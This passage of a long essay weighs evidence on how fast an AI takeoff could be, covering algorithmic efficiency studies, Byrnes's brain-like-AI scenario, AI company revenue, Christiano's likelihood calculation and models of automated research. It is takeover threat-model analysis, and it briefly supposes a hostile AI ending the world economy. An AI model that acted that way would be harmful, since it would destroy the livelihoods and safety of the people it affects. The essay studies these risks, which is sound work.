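Rivals caught up within a few months. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. The invention appears in the overall capability measures as a change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that Epoch's index has grown faster since 2024, and that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

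The fact that leads have lasted only a few months counts against the strong form only if the takeoff lasts longer than that. If a new idea brought superhuman AI within days, a competitor's ability to copy it months later would hardly matter. The better evidence is that the discoverers gained so little while they were ahead. Google had a better translator, and OpenAI had a model that was much better at mathematics and science but not at everything.

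### Where the efficiency gains came from

Three famous cases could be misleading, so several researchers have tried to estimate how much each source contributed to algorithmic progress overall. They usually start from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that developers in 2023 needed only about 1/22,000 of the computation they needed in 2012 to bring a language model to a given level of performance.

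To find the inventions responsible, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same error. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with the LSTM, the leading word-by-word design before the transformer. When they included published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total factor was still below 100.

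Most of the missing gains appear only at large scale. When the researchers trained both designs at a range of sizes, error fell faster with added computation in transformers than in LSTMs. Suppose, with made-up exponents, that the avoidable part of the error falls with computation C as C^(−0.05) in the old design and C^(−0.06) in the new one, and that the two are equal at C = 1. To match the new design at computation C, the old design needs C^1.2, which is C^0.2 times as much. That is about 4 times as much when C is a thousand and 16 times as much when C is a million. Someone who compared each year's models with the old design would therefore see steady progress as computation grew, even if nobody had invented anything since the switch.

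In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from a factor of 7.9 to 29 as the target error became lower. Gundlach and colleagues extended the measured curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations and obtained this division:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla recipe | 3.7 | 16% |
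| All other improvements included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Part of this result fits the sudden-insight scenario. Progress came mostly from one idea, followed by years of small refinements, so a very large invention is possible. But the gain depended on computing power. At a fixed budget of 10¹⁶ operations, small enough for a researcher working in a basement, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress brought a gain of perhaps a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would have brought through better chips.

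If the next great idea also depends on scale, a small team could discover it but lack the computation to use it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI's abilities only as long as there is enough training computation to exploit them. A sudden leap in algorithms would then produce no further gain until more computation was available. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that such ideas become easier to find as budgets grow. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, so somebody would soon notice the improvement.

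The exact shares are much less certain than the table suggests. Ho's Epoch AI article *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the result depends on extrapolating a curve across about five powers of ten. It also notes that AI improved during the previous year without much growth in training computation, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependent inventions would.

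For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of each year's published model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their earliest design, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the results don't rule out a huge gain from the transformer itself. Most of the measured progress after the transformer came from collecting, cleaning and selecting text. The split could be different in large models, where Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less. They also think many design changes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which their small experiments could not measure.

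This record makes the strong form of the sudden-insight scenario very unlikely for AI that resembles today's. The largest invention needed years of growing budgets to produce its gains, and much of the remaining progress came from laborious work on data. The way these inventions unfolded is stronger evidence than their number, because someone who thought one major invention in ten would be decisive would still have given a 73% chance to three in a row that were not. Eight people did find an idea responsible for most of the efficiency gains measured over a decade, so we cannot rule out an equally powerful idea that works on small computers.

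### Byrnes's new paradigm

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI could work on the same principles as the brain, believes a single decisive insight exists. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. He expects language models never to reach superintelligence, so he considers their trends irrelevant. He thinks someone will eventually discover a different kind of learning algorithm.

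His main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Byrnes regards it as a roughly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and repeats the same basic structure about 100 million times. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets with this one design, which was not modified for those tasks. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

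Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI of this kind could run on about one gaming graphics card, and that training it from scratch would take no more hardware. He expects training to need less than a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, or at most about 2 × 10²² operations. That is tiny by 2026 standards, but nearly 900 times what the larger transformer of 2017 used. He thinks training might take a couple of weeks on ten or so data-centre chips. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford it.

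Byrnes also expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work. In the AI 2027 scenario, the same gap takes millions of person-years. He puts the calendar time at two years at most, and possibly zero if a single training run passes both levels. This takeoff would be sharp even if the AI never improved itself.

The gap is short because language models get much of their ability by imitating human text, while a brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch. Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess entirely by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but the same method then takes it far beyond that level with little extra effort. Until a brain-like AI can do something that language models cannot, it will attract little money or attention,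 so most of the difficult work will happen while it still looks unimportant.

Ryan Greenblatt objected in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that a simple core does not imply quick development. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but reaching their present level took many years. He expects the first working version of a new method to be far less efficient than the brain, perhaps by a factor of a thousand. A company with a large data centre could then use it to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine the new method with language models, which would spread its benefits over a longer period. Greenblatt estimated that an AlphaZero-style Go program needs 30 to 300 times more computation to get from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play.

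Evolution gives some support to this objection. It works through small changes that mostly have to be useful at the time, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that each helped on their own. Engineers who found only some of those parts might build a moderately capable AI first. But people who copy a finished machine, such as a steam engine, can assemble its parts in any order, so the copy may not work until the last part is in place.

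In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues from history that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 amount to less than a factor of ten. If developers get close to the best possible version of an idea that quickly, a new idea should mature quickly too. His main example is nanochat, which matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing instead of about $43,000. He divides this 600-fold reduction in cost into factors of roughly 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the hardware and 8 for better data.

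Byrnes does not consider this analogy strong evidence, and readers disputed his accounting. A comment on the first version of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that he leaves reasoning training out of the efficiency gains, although it lets a smaller model match a larger one. But his figures help clarify the disagreement. Excluding gains from hardware and data, the improvement in nanochat is a factor of 12.5. If the first brain-like AI were 12.5 times less efficient than a mature one, it would need about a dozen gaming cards instead of one, which any university could afford. If it were a thousand times less efficient, as Greenblatt suggests, it would need a thousand cards, and large companies would probably get there first. Nobody has built a brain-like AI, so we can't yet measure which figure is closer.

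### His replies to four objections

Such a powerful method could exist even though no one has found it yet. Byrnes concedes that simple, very profitable inventions rarely wait for years after they become possible, but he gives examples of some that did, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. The cortex is much stronger evidence than these examples because it shows that an undiscovered algorithm exists, and decades of failure show only that the algorithm is hard to find. But the cortex does not show that people will find it soon, or that the first version they build will be cheap.

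Critics also say that language models will reach superintelligence before any rival method gets started. Byrnes replies that they never will, though his essay doesn't argue for this, and adds that we should find out quite soon. This is his weakest reply, because the evidence since then has mostly counted against it, with the time horizons of the best models growing about twentyfold. His prediction could still prove right, but it needs more defence than it did in 2025.

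Another objection is that a new paradigm would be just another kind of machine learning and would develop in the familiar way. Byrnes answers that learning algorithms can differ greatly in how performance grows with computation, and cites the difference between LSTMs and transformers. This example does show that a new design can overturn old trends, but the transformer's advantage was small with little hardware and large with a lot, the opposite of what he expects from the next paradigm.

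The remaining objection is that language-model agents will discover the new paradigm, which would make it part of the gradual automation of research. Byrnes doubts this. He expects language models to remain research tools, like Google or a programming library. He would hardly care if he were wrong, because his concern is the world after the discovery. That focus is reasonable, but a takeoff could go quite differently in a world that already has many AI systems capable of research than in one where a small group makes the discovery alone.

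### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes argued that rewards do not guarantee discovery. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, which nobody had proved despite the prospect of a million-dollar prize and lasting fame. He added that the proof need not be complicated, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

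An important idea can stay out of reach for a long time even when everyone knows it would be valuable. Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as his example of an unsolved problem. It has now been proved, but it still supports his point, because talented people failed to prove it for 167 years.

How the problem was solved fits Byrnes's scenario less well. He had imagined a critic saying that companies could have solved it by spending billions, and had replied that this might or might not be true. The proof came from inside one of the companies that spend billions on general-purpose AI. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes a joint effort in which Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A programming library does not make such suggestions, so the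 episode counts against Byrnes's view of language models as ordinary tools, though it does not show that they could find a new paradigm unaided.

The proof is not elegant either, so far. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and gave up after more than 250,000 pages. Someone may still find a short proof, because an AI can easily take a needlessly long route. For now, the example does not support the idea that hard problems have simple answers.

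Even a short proof would have supported only part of the analogy, because a proof with a gap does not establish the theorem, whereas a mediocre learning algorithm can still be useful. We can learn from the history of the Riemann hypothesis that ideas may remain undiscovered for a long time, but very little about how quickly a new kind of AI would improve once it began to work.

### What could count against the new-paradigm version

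Byrnes's claim that language-model trends do not bear on his scenario is only partly right. The scenario requires that language models fail to reach superintelligence first, that someone find the new method, and that the method then be cheap and quick to develop. Language-model trends are little evidence about the new method itself, but they are some evidence about whether it will arrive in time. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone gives language models an 80% chance of falling short and, if they do, gives the other two conditions a 25% chance of both being met. The scenario then has a 20% chance. If further progress in language models lowers the 80% to 40%, the scenario's chance falls to 10%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the brain.

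Byrnes thinks no language model will ever write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year, all without human help. If one did, his central premise would be wrong. Steady progress towards this, with less and less human help, would be weaker evidence against the premise.

His claims about the new method are harder to test before it arrives. He expects brain-like AI to look unimpressive until two years or less before superintelligence, so both he and his critics would predict its present obscurity. In 2025 he guessed that it would probably take 5 to 25 years to arrive, so its absence in 2026 is little evidence against him either.

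A brain-like AI that partly worked would provide better evidence. If one did valuable intellectual work that language models could not do, and then took five years and thousands of researchers to reach superhuman ability, the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years would be wrong. If the first capable version needed a large data centre, the scenario would be wrong that it could run in a basement. Byrnes allows for some early profits in a niche such as robotics, so a modest business there would be only weak evidence against his scenario.

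### If AI agents make the discovery

If AI agents find the new paradigm, the sudden-insight scenario merges with the research-feedback scenario. The companies with the best agents and the most computing power for experiments would be the most likely to find it. AI that can do original research would already exist, which would give some warning, but the insight could still be a shock because a company might set thousands of agents to work on the first crude version at once. Thirty person-years of research could then take days or weeks, unless the training runs were slow.

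Rivals with similar agents might make the same discovery soon afterwards, or copy it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an existing level of AI falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At that rate, a competitor with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in about seven to ten months. That would prevent a lasting monopoly if the takeoff took two years, but not if it took a month.

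In mid-2026 agents were still poor at a much easier version of this work. METR (2026) compared the cost of human and AI effort on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each further 1% improvement took very roughly $2,500 of human labour. AI agents achieved more for the money only up to a budget somewhere between zero and $3,000, and above that human researchers did better. The contest rewards refinements to a known method, so the results are weak evidence about who will find a fundamentally new one.

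## Economic data before any takeoff

The no-prior-impact scenario is easier to test than the new-paradigm version because it implies that AI companies will earn little, and few other businesses will use their products, right up to the takeoff. The economic record to late 2026 contradicts a literal reading of this scenario. It is much weaker evidence against a version in which AI becomes a large industry but remains small relative to the world economy.

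### Revenue, investment and adoption

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because the company had to disclose its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). An amended filing added third-quarter revenue of $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI is still private, and the figure for its third-quarter revenue, almost three times that of a year earlier, comes from an unnamed source (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*).

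| Revenue in the quarter | July to September 2025 | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| OpenAI | about $3.5 billion | about $6.8 billion | $10 billion |
| Together | about $5 billion | about $18 billion | $27 billion |

The two earlier OpenAI figures are calculated from its growth rates. At their third-quarter pace, the two companies together earn about $108 billion a year, more than five times as much as a year earlier. Google, Microsoft and several Chinese companies also sell AI, so the whole industry earns more.

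Newspapers more often quote a run rate, which takes the revenue of a short period and extends it to a year. Run rates are useful for following a trend. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives Anthropic's as $87 million in January 2024 and over $47 billion in late May 2026, so it doubled about every three months. But companies calculate run rates differently, so revenue from a completed quarter is safer evidence. In late September 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. The two reports differ by about $20 billion for late September. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue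 Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, OpenAI adds a projection of the coming year's usage to its subscription income, which can make the figure optimistic.

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing power and the buildings and equipment that supply it. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments outside that total. The original filing listed $630 billion of infrastructure contracts, and Tully points out that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value. These commitments show that the companies and their suppliers are betting on a very large market for AI, but they depend on expectations of future sales, so they are not separate evidence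 that AI is already useful.

AI adoption is wide but mostly shallow. A quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

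### Christiano's revenue calculation

In 2023 Paul Christiano proposed a way to use AI revenue as evidence about takeoff before any takeoff begins. On the slow view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before economic growth becomes explosive. On the fast view they earn less, but its supporters had not said how much less, so Christiano supplied a range, from $10 million a year, consistent with a project of ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, just below the slow forecast. He spread the fast-view probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so revenue before takeoff was as likely to peak between $10 million and $100 million as between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

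The range contains six tenfold steps. Revenue of $1 billion is two steps up, or a third of the way. If takeoff is fast, revenue has a two-thirds chance of getting that far first, whereas if takeoff is slow it is practically certain to. Dividing 1 by 2/3 gives a likelihood ratio of 3/2 in favour of slow takeoff. At $100 billion, revenue has passed four of the six steps. The chance of getting that far under fast takeoff is one third, and the ratio is 3. For revenue of R dollars a year, the general formula is

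likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − log₁₀(R / 10⁷) / 6).

Christiano also suggested a more generous ceiling of $100 trillion, which changes the 6 in the formula to a 7.

| AI revenue per year | Ratio with a $10 trillion ceiling | Ratio with a $100 trillion ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| $100 billion | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| $108 billion (Anthropic and OpenAI, late 2026) | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| $1 trillion | 6.0 | 3.5 |

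A 50% prior on fast takeoff falls to about 25% with the lower ceiling and 30% with the higher one. Someone who already updated when revenue passed $1 billion would apply only the rest of the ratio, a factor of about 2, which is modest for a hundredfold increase in revenue.

The exact revenue figure hardly matters on a logarithmic scale. If the rest of the industry earned as much as Anthropic and OpenAI combined, the ratio would rise from 3.1 to 3.6. Christiano thought cost might be a steadier measure than revenue, since AI companies may use much of their AI's output themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating costs were about $41 billion in the third quarter, or $164 billion annualized, which gives a ratio of 3.4.

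As long as revenue keeps rising without a takeoff, the calculation can only favour slow takeoff. Christiano compared this to two people who disagree about when the world will end. One expects it to end on a fixed date, and the other thinks every moment before that date is equally likely. Each day the world doesn't end counts a little against the second person, and only the end of the world would prove them right.

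### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes objected that Christiano had invented a forecast for the fast takeoff view and then counted it against that view. Byrnes's belief in fast takeoff concerned a kind of AI that did not yet exist, and implied nothing about sales of language models. To forecast those sales, he would look at what the models could do and how large the markets were. He compared Christiano's method to testing the law of conservation of energy against the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The law does not predict that half-life, so it would be absurd to assign it an even spread of predictions from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe and then count the measured value against the law.

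Christiano answered that any belief about takeoff speed implies something about the impact of earlier AI. If language models transformed the world first, Byrnes's kind of AI would arrive as part of a slow takeoff, or its arrival would no longer be the most important event. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect earlier AI to stay below some level of impact, perhaps $10 trillion a year. If their only doubt is about impacts between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, revenue below $1 trillion is no evidence against them. But Christiano asked what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion and rule out one of $10 trillion.

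Byrnes accepted this consequence of his view. He expected language models to level off while they mainly assisted skilled people, with an effect at most comparable to the internet's or the car's. He also thought the first billion dollars had been obvious long in advance, since the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s. A theory that predicts both an obvious billion and a controversial hundred trillion should gain almost no credibility when the billion arrives. Christiano disagreed that the billion was obvious, because he had not taken it for granted that a program trained to imitate human text could handle customer support, write advertisements or help programmers.

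Byrnes has the stronger argument about method. The ratio of 3 depends on the even spread, which no supporter of fast takeoff had proposed. Starting the range at $1 billion removes the part he considered obvious. That leaves four tenfold steps below $10 trillion, and revenue has passed about two of them, so the ratio is 2.0, or 1.7 with the higher ceiling. Someone who was confident in 2023 that language models would become as large a business as the internet should hardly update.

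But his analogy works only for a theory that makes no prediction about the quantity. The no-prior-impact scenario predicts that weaker AI will have little impact, so its believers have to put a limit on revenue or some similar measure. Christiano's calculation is a reasonable test of that scenario but a poor test of Byrnes's own new-paradigm version, which could be true even if the language-model industry is large.

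Byrnes also remarked in 2023 that a billion dollars was surprisingly low to him, and tiny beside an information technology industry worth over a trillion dollars a year. Anthropic and OpenAI now earn about $110 billion a year. If their revenue grew another tenfold, to about $1.1 trillion, it would still be far below the economic impact of the internet, which he put at more than $10 trillion.

Some defenders of fast takeoff say its proponents never denied that earlier systems would be useful. They say the argument was always that AI could improve itself rapidly with little human involvement, and that a profitable chatbot has no bearing on that. This is largely true of the explicit claims, including Yudkowsky's prediction about GDP. Others, recalling his debates with Christiano, say the two would have talked past each other less if Yudkowsky had pictured a world already full of AI. Both accounts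 can be right. Yudkowsky did not rule out a large AI industry, but Christiano predicted one, so its arrival supports Christiano's view more.

A reader of *the tables have turned on ai sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that rising revenue also fits an investment bubble, or narrow applications that are useful but will not lead to human-level AI soon. That is a good objection to treating revenue as proof that language models will become superhuman. It gives little support to the strong form of the no-prior-impact scenario, because narrow but useful applications are an economic effect too. A bubble would support that form more if customers were paying for tools that did nothing for them. McKinsey's flat 37% is some evidence that they were. However, Anthropic had 11,900 business customers spending at an annual rate above $100,000, up from 950 in September 2025, and it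 is unlikely that so many firms were buying something useless.

### Large in dollars and small beside the world economy

In the strong form of the no-prior-impact scenario, weaker AI earns almost nothing and hardly anyone relies on it before superhuman AI arrives. Two companies now have $108 billion of yearly revenue and a quarter of US businesses use AI, so this form is untenable for AI that grows out of today's systems. It could be true only if superhuman AI had already been built in secret, and nothing suggests that.

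In the weak form, AI may become a large industry, but its effect stays small relative to the world economy until the takeoff. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so revenue of $108 billion is about 0.09% of it. If world output grows by 3% a year, it increases by $108 billion every eleven days.

This share measures impact only roughly. It can understate the effect, because a company that pays $1,000 for AI may save $10,000 of labour, and the saving does not appear in the AI company's accounts. Even if customers gained ten dollars for every dollar they spent, the benefit would be only about 0.9% of world output. Revenue can also overstate the effect, since part of it pays for chips and electricity that would have had other uses. Under any of these assumptions, the current AI industry is far too small to count against the weak form.

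The boundary between the two forms depends on what someone meant by a notable effect. Davidson's figure of $3 trillion a year added to the world economy is a useful marker because he chose it before the industry grew. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue would have to grow about 28-fold to reach that figure on its own. It grew by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and at that rate would reach $3 trillion a year in a little over two years.

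### The output-doubling test

Under Christiano's 2018 test, a takeoff counts as slow only if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. If growth goes from about 3% a year to 100% without such a four-year doubling in between, the takeoff is fast. The test does not depend on how much AI companies earn.

On a short timeline, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, because world output would not have time to double over four years before it first doubles in one. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 and output doubles during 2028. For takeoff to count as slow, output would have to double over the four years from 2024 to 2027. With 3% annual growth through 2026, it would have to grow 83% in 2027. If superintelligence arrives a year later and output doubles in 2029, output would have to grow 37% in both 2027 and 2028. No economic statistic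 from 2026 points to growth that fast.

Christiano now takes such a short timeline seriously. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as seeing "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth.

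AI slightly worse than superhuman may well come first, as Christiano argued in 2018. But if it exists for only six months before something better replaces it, most companies will not have changed how they work in that time. His argument requires precursors that are good enough, and his test also requires them to be around long enough to spread through the economy. Whether they are depends as much on the speed of AI research as on the quality of the precursors.

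The test works well for questions about economic growth, but a takeoff that is fast in the usual sense can also count as slow under it. Superintelligence might arrive at the end of 2027 and then need years to build factories, obtain permits and win customers. If world output grew by 20% a year from 2028 to 2031, it would double in those four years, and the takeoff would count as slow even though AI had gone from human-level to far beyond it in months. If a hostile AI ended the world economy first, as Yudkowsky fears, neither doubling would happen.

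### Slower revenue growth and faster progress

Patel also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing when METR had found that the pace of AI progress had doubled. Cotra discusses that finding for Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue growth did slow, from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, or from about 35% to 14% a month. The increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. Forlini reports that OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was about 20% below the company's own expectations.

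Price cuts explain only a little of the slowdown. New model versions and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to its filing. If customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, growth would have been about 51% instead of 47%. A shortage of computing power may have mattered more. Nolan reports that Anthropic paid far more for short-term capacity than for capacity under its long contracts, which suggests that it needed more than it had arranged. If the company could not serve all the demand, its slower growth is weak evidence about how useful its models were.

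The growth of the first half was also hard to repeat. Anthropic's number of large customers had grown more than twelvefold in less than a year, and the supply of big companies ready to adopt AI is limited. OpenAI also faced competition from Google and Anthropic, which were winning customers, and GPT-6.2 was poorly received. When a customer leaves OpenAI for a rival, OpenAI's revenue falls but the industry's does not necessarily fall, so OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn does not show that total spending on AI stopped growing.

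Another possible explanation is that test results exaggerate how much the models have improved at real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with the length of tasks that AI completed inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that the models' usefulness is limited partly because they lack basic learning abilities.

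A constant gap between tests and real work would explain why revenue is low, but the gap would have to widen to explain why revenue growth slowed. Naam reports that it did widen, citing OpenAI's internal task length, which grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. This evidence covers one company over four months. A widening gap fits the revenue figures for the same period, but so do the shortage of computing power and the difficulty of finding new customers, and the accounts do not separate these causes.

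Before the slowdown, revenue seemed to agree with the other measures. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used three methods to estimate when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI programmers. The methods were based on revenue, METR's time horizons and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, and they produced similar dates. If capability continues to accelerate and revenue does not, the methods will give different dates, and economic data will become a less useful warning of what AI can do.

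Slower revenue growth would then make the weak form of the no-prior-impact scenario more likely, because the scenario depends on how much AI earns when takeoff begins. That amount depends on how fast revenue grows and how soon AI becomes capable enough for takeoff. The following figures start from AI revenue of $108 billion and hold world output at $120 trillion.

| Years until superhuman AI | Share of world output if revenue doubles each year | Share if revenue grows fivefold each year |
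|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 56% |

If superhuman AI arrives within two years, AI revenue will probably still be a small part of the world economy, even if it keeps growing as fast as it did in the past year. If superhuman AI takes four years, fivefold yearly revenue growth would mean that AI had transformed the economy before the takeoff, making the weak form false, but yearly doubling would not rule it out.

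### Models that companies do not sell

Revenue measures only the AI that companies sell. When Anthropic uses a model for its own research, the work appears in its accounts only as a cost until it leads to a product. Companies may also hold back a model because it is dangerous, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. If time horizons double every four months and companies keep their best model internal for six months, customers are buying AI with about a third of the best model's time horizon.

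That delay matters little while progress takes years, but it could hide most of a takeoff that lasts a few months. In the interview with Patel, Christiano explained why people could have very little chance of competing with the abilities of an AI trained entirely inside a data centre. A company might therefore go from selling ordinary assistants to having superhuman AI without releasing any of the intermediate systems to customers. Nobody would get any warning from quarterly accounts, which appear weeks after the quarter ends.

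Financial pressure makes a long delay less plausible. Anthropic owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power whether or not it uses that power, and OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more in 2026 than it takes in, as Forlini reports. Neither can easily afford to keep its most profitable product off the market for years while rivals sell theirs. But a company that expected superhuman AI within months might accept the loss and use its computing power for research instead of serving customers. Its revenue could then stall just as its AI was improving fastest. This would look much like weak demand, and outsiders could not distinguish the two without information from inside the companies.

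## Formal models of progress before and after AI does the research

Information from inside the companies would help, but even a perfect record of past progress might not settle whether the research-feedback scenario will happen. In a standard economic model of research, the same smooth trend can lead to very different futures.

### One trend with two explanations

Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a given computer can do, and let R stand for research input, the effort that goes into improving the software. The model relates them by

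growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, doubling the research input makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A slows further progress by about 29% unless research input grows. Dividing λ by β gives r, the returns to research, which is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

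If human research input grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of A settles at r × n. Faster progress would slow down because ideas would become harder to find too quickly for the growth in research input to offset, and slower progress would speed up for the opposite reason. Once the growth rate settles, A follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart, whatever the value of r.

Suppose β is 0.5 and software efficiency triples every year, which is a continuous growth rate of about 1.1. Research input must then be growing at a rate of about 0.79 (2.2-fold a year) if r is 1.4, or about 1.57 (4.8-fold a year) if r is 0.7, and both combinations produce exactly the same efficiency trend.

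### What happens after automation

If AI takes over all the research while the hardware stays fixed, the number of AI researchers the hardware can run, and therefore R, is proportional to A. The growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^λ × A^(−β), which equals A^(β(r−1)). The exponent is 0.2 when r = 1.4, so progress speeds up as the software improves, but it is −0.15 when r = 0.7, so progress slows down.

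Automation would probably also bring an immediate speed-up, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it has human ones. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) puts this speed-up at 2 to 20 times, based on very speculative estimates. The table assumes a factor of five, which raises the growth rate from 1.1 to 5.5. After t years of automation, A = (1 − 1.1t)^(−5) if r = 1.4, and A = (1 + 0.825t)^6.67 if r = 0.7.

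| Months after automation | Gain in A at the old pace | Gain with r = 0.7 | Gain with r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3-fold | 3.5-fold | 5-fold |
| 6 | 1.7-fold | 10-fold | 54-fold |
| 9 | 2.3-fold | 25-fold | 6,100-fold |
| 10 | 2.5-fold | 33-fold | 250,000-fold |
| 10.9 | 2.7-fold | 42-fold | infinite |

With r = 1.4, the formula reaches infinity after about 11 months. No software can be infinitely efficient, so physical limits or delays would slow growth before then. With r = 0.7, A grows about 40-fold in the same 11 months, while its growth rate falls from 5.5 to 3.1. That much progress would have taken about three and a half years at the old rate of 1.1, and the growth rate would take almost five years to fall back to that level. A value of r below 1 therefore rules out a runaway acceleration from software alone, but not a fast takeoff.

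The dates depend heavily on the initial speed-up. With r = 1.4, the formula reaches infinity 2.3 years after a twofold speed-up and less than three months after a twentyfold one. The comparison also favors r = 0.7, because duplication wastes more effort when λ is 0.35. A fivefold speed-up then requires about 100 times the research input, compared with 10 times when λ is 0.7.

A straight line before automation is equally likely under both values of r, so it doesn't favor either. The ratio of progress to input growth is more useful. With progress at 1.1, the ratio is 1.4 if input growth is 0.79 and 0.7 if it is 1.57. To learn r from the record, researchers need to measure both rates, and the relation between them has to hold once AI replaces people and the hardware stops growing.

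### Estimates of r

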